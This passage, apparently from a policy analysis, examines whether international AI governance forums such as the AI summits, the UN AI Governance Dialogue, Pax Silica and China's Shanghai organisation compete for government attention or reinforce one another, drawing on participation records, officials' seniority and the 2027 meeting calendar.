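Some governments seem to see no need to choose between forums, which suggests that joining one does not make them less likely to attend another. Kenya has endorsed a text at all four AI summits, belongs to the Network of testing institutes, took part in the G7's discussions at Évian as a partner, and signed the Shanghai agreement a month later. Indonesia has also endorsed all four summit texts and signed in Shanghai. In June 2026 Kazakhstan joined Pax Silica, an American initiative to secure supplies of chips and minerals, and in July it became a founding member of China's organisation.

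There is also direct evidence that the forums contribute to one another. India's IT ministry hosted the ministers' council of the Global Partnership on AI, now tied to the OECD, in New Delhi alongside the summit, according to the OECD's *Summary statement of the GPAI Co-Chairs* (2026). The Global Network Initiative describes how submissions that campaigners made during and after the summit went into the UN Dialogue.

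Some people and states also take leading roles in more than one forum. Anne Bouverot, France's envoy for the Paris summit, co-chaired the UN's AI Governance Dialogue in Geneva five months later with a regulator from the United Arab Emirates (Al Mesmar and Bouverot, 2025, *2025 AI Governance Dialogue Co-Chairs Statement*). South Korea hosted the second AI summit and will co-chair the second Dialogue. The organisers of the first Dialogue titled its closing plenary "Dialogue of Dialogues".

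The evidence for rivalry mostly concerns the great powers and the rank of the officials they send. Xi Jinping opened the Shanghai conference in person, but China sent a vice minister to New Delhi. The United States sent senior officials to New Delhi and an adviser to the UN. In June it also got 34 other governments to sign a statement on AI at its Pax Silica summit. Each power sends its most senior officials to events where it controls the guest list or expects to sell something. Tanner and colleagues report a worry that Pax Silica and the Shanghai organisation will together deepen the division into two camps.

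A few smaller states may also favor one forum over another. South Africa has endorsed only one of the four summit texts, the Paris statement, but was among the first to sign in Shanghai. It may prefer a body in which developing countries are the majority, or it may just have been too slow to endorse the other texts.

China says its organisation will support the UN, and Secretary-General Guterres attended the signing. Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026) quotes him calling the organisation a "natural development" of the governance initiative that Xi launched in 2023. He is unlikely to have gone if he saw it as a rival, but he also has an interest in being on good terms with every forum. China Economic Review, by contrast, describes the organisation as a push to shape the rules outside the UN system.

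On this evidence, the forums compete little for attendance but more over which subjects they handle. If governments settle incident reporting in one forum, they have less reason to raise it in another, and each government will prefer the forum where it has the most influence. The United States and China may not use any of these forums for the subjects that worry them most. The Center on International Cooperation counts a narrow deal on AI incidents, which the two countries reached between themselves, among the main developments of September 2026.

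Competition for officials' time will increase in 2027. The second UN Dialogue is in New York in early May, and the AI summit is in Geneva seven weeks later. The review of the Global Digital Compact comes in September, and Britain wants a G20 agreement on AI that year. The United States and China can staff all of these, but a foreign ministry with two people working on AI will have to choose which drafts to read.
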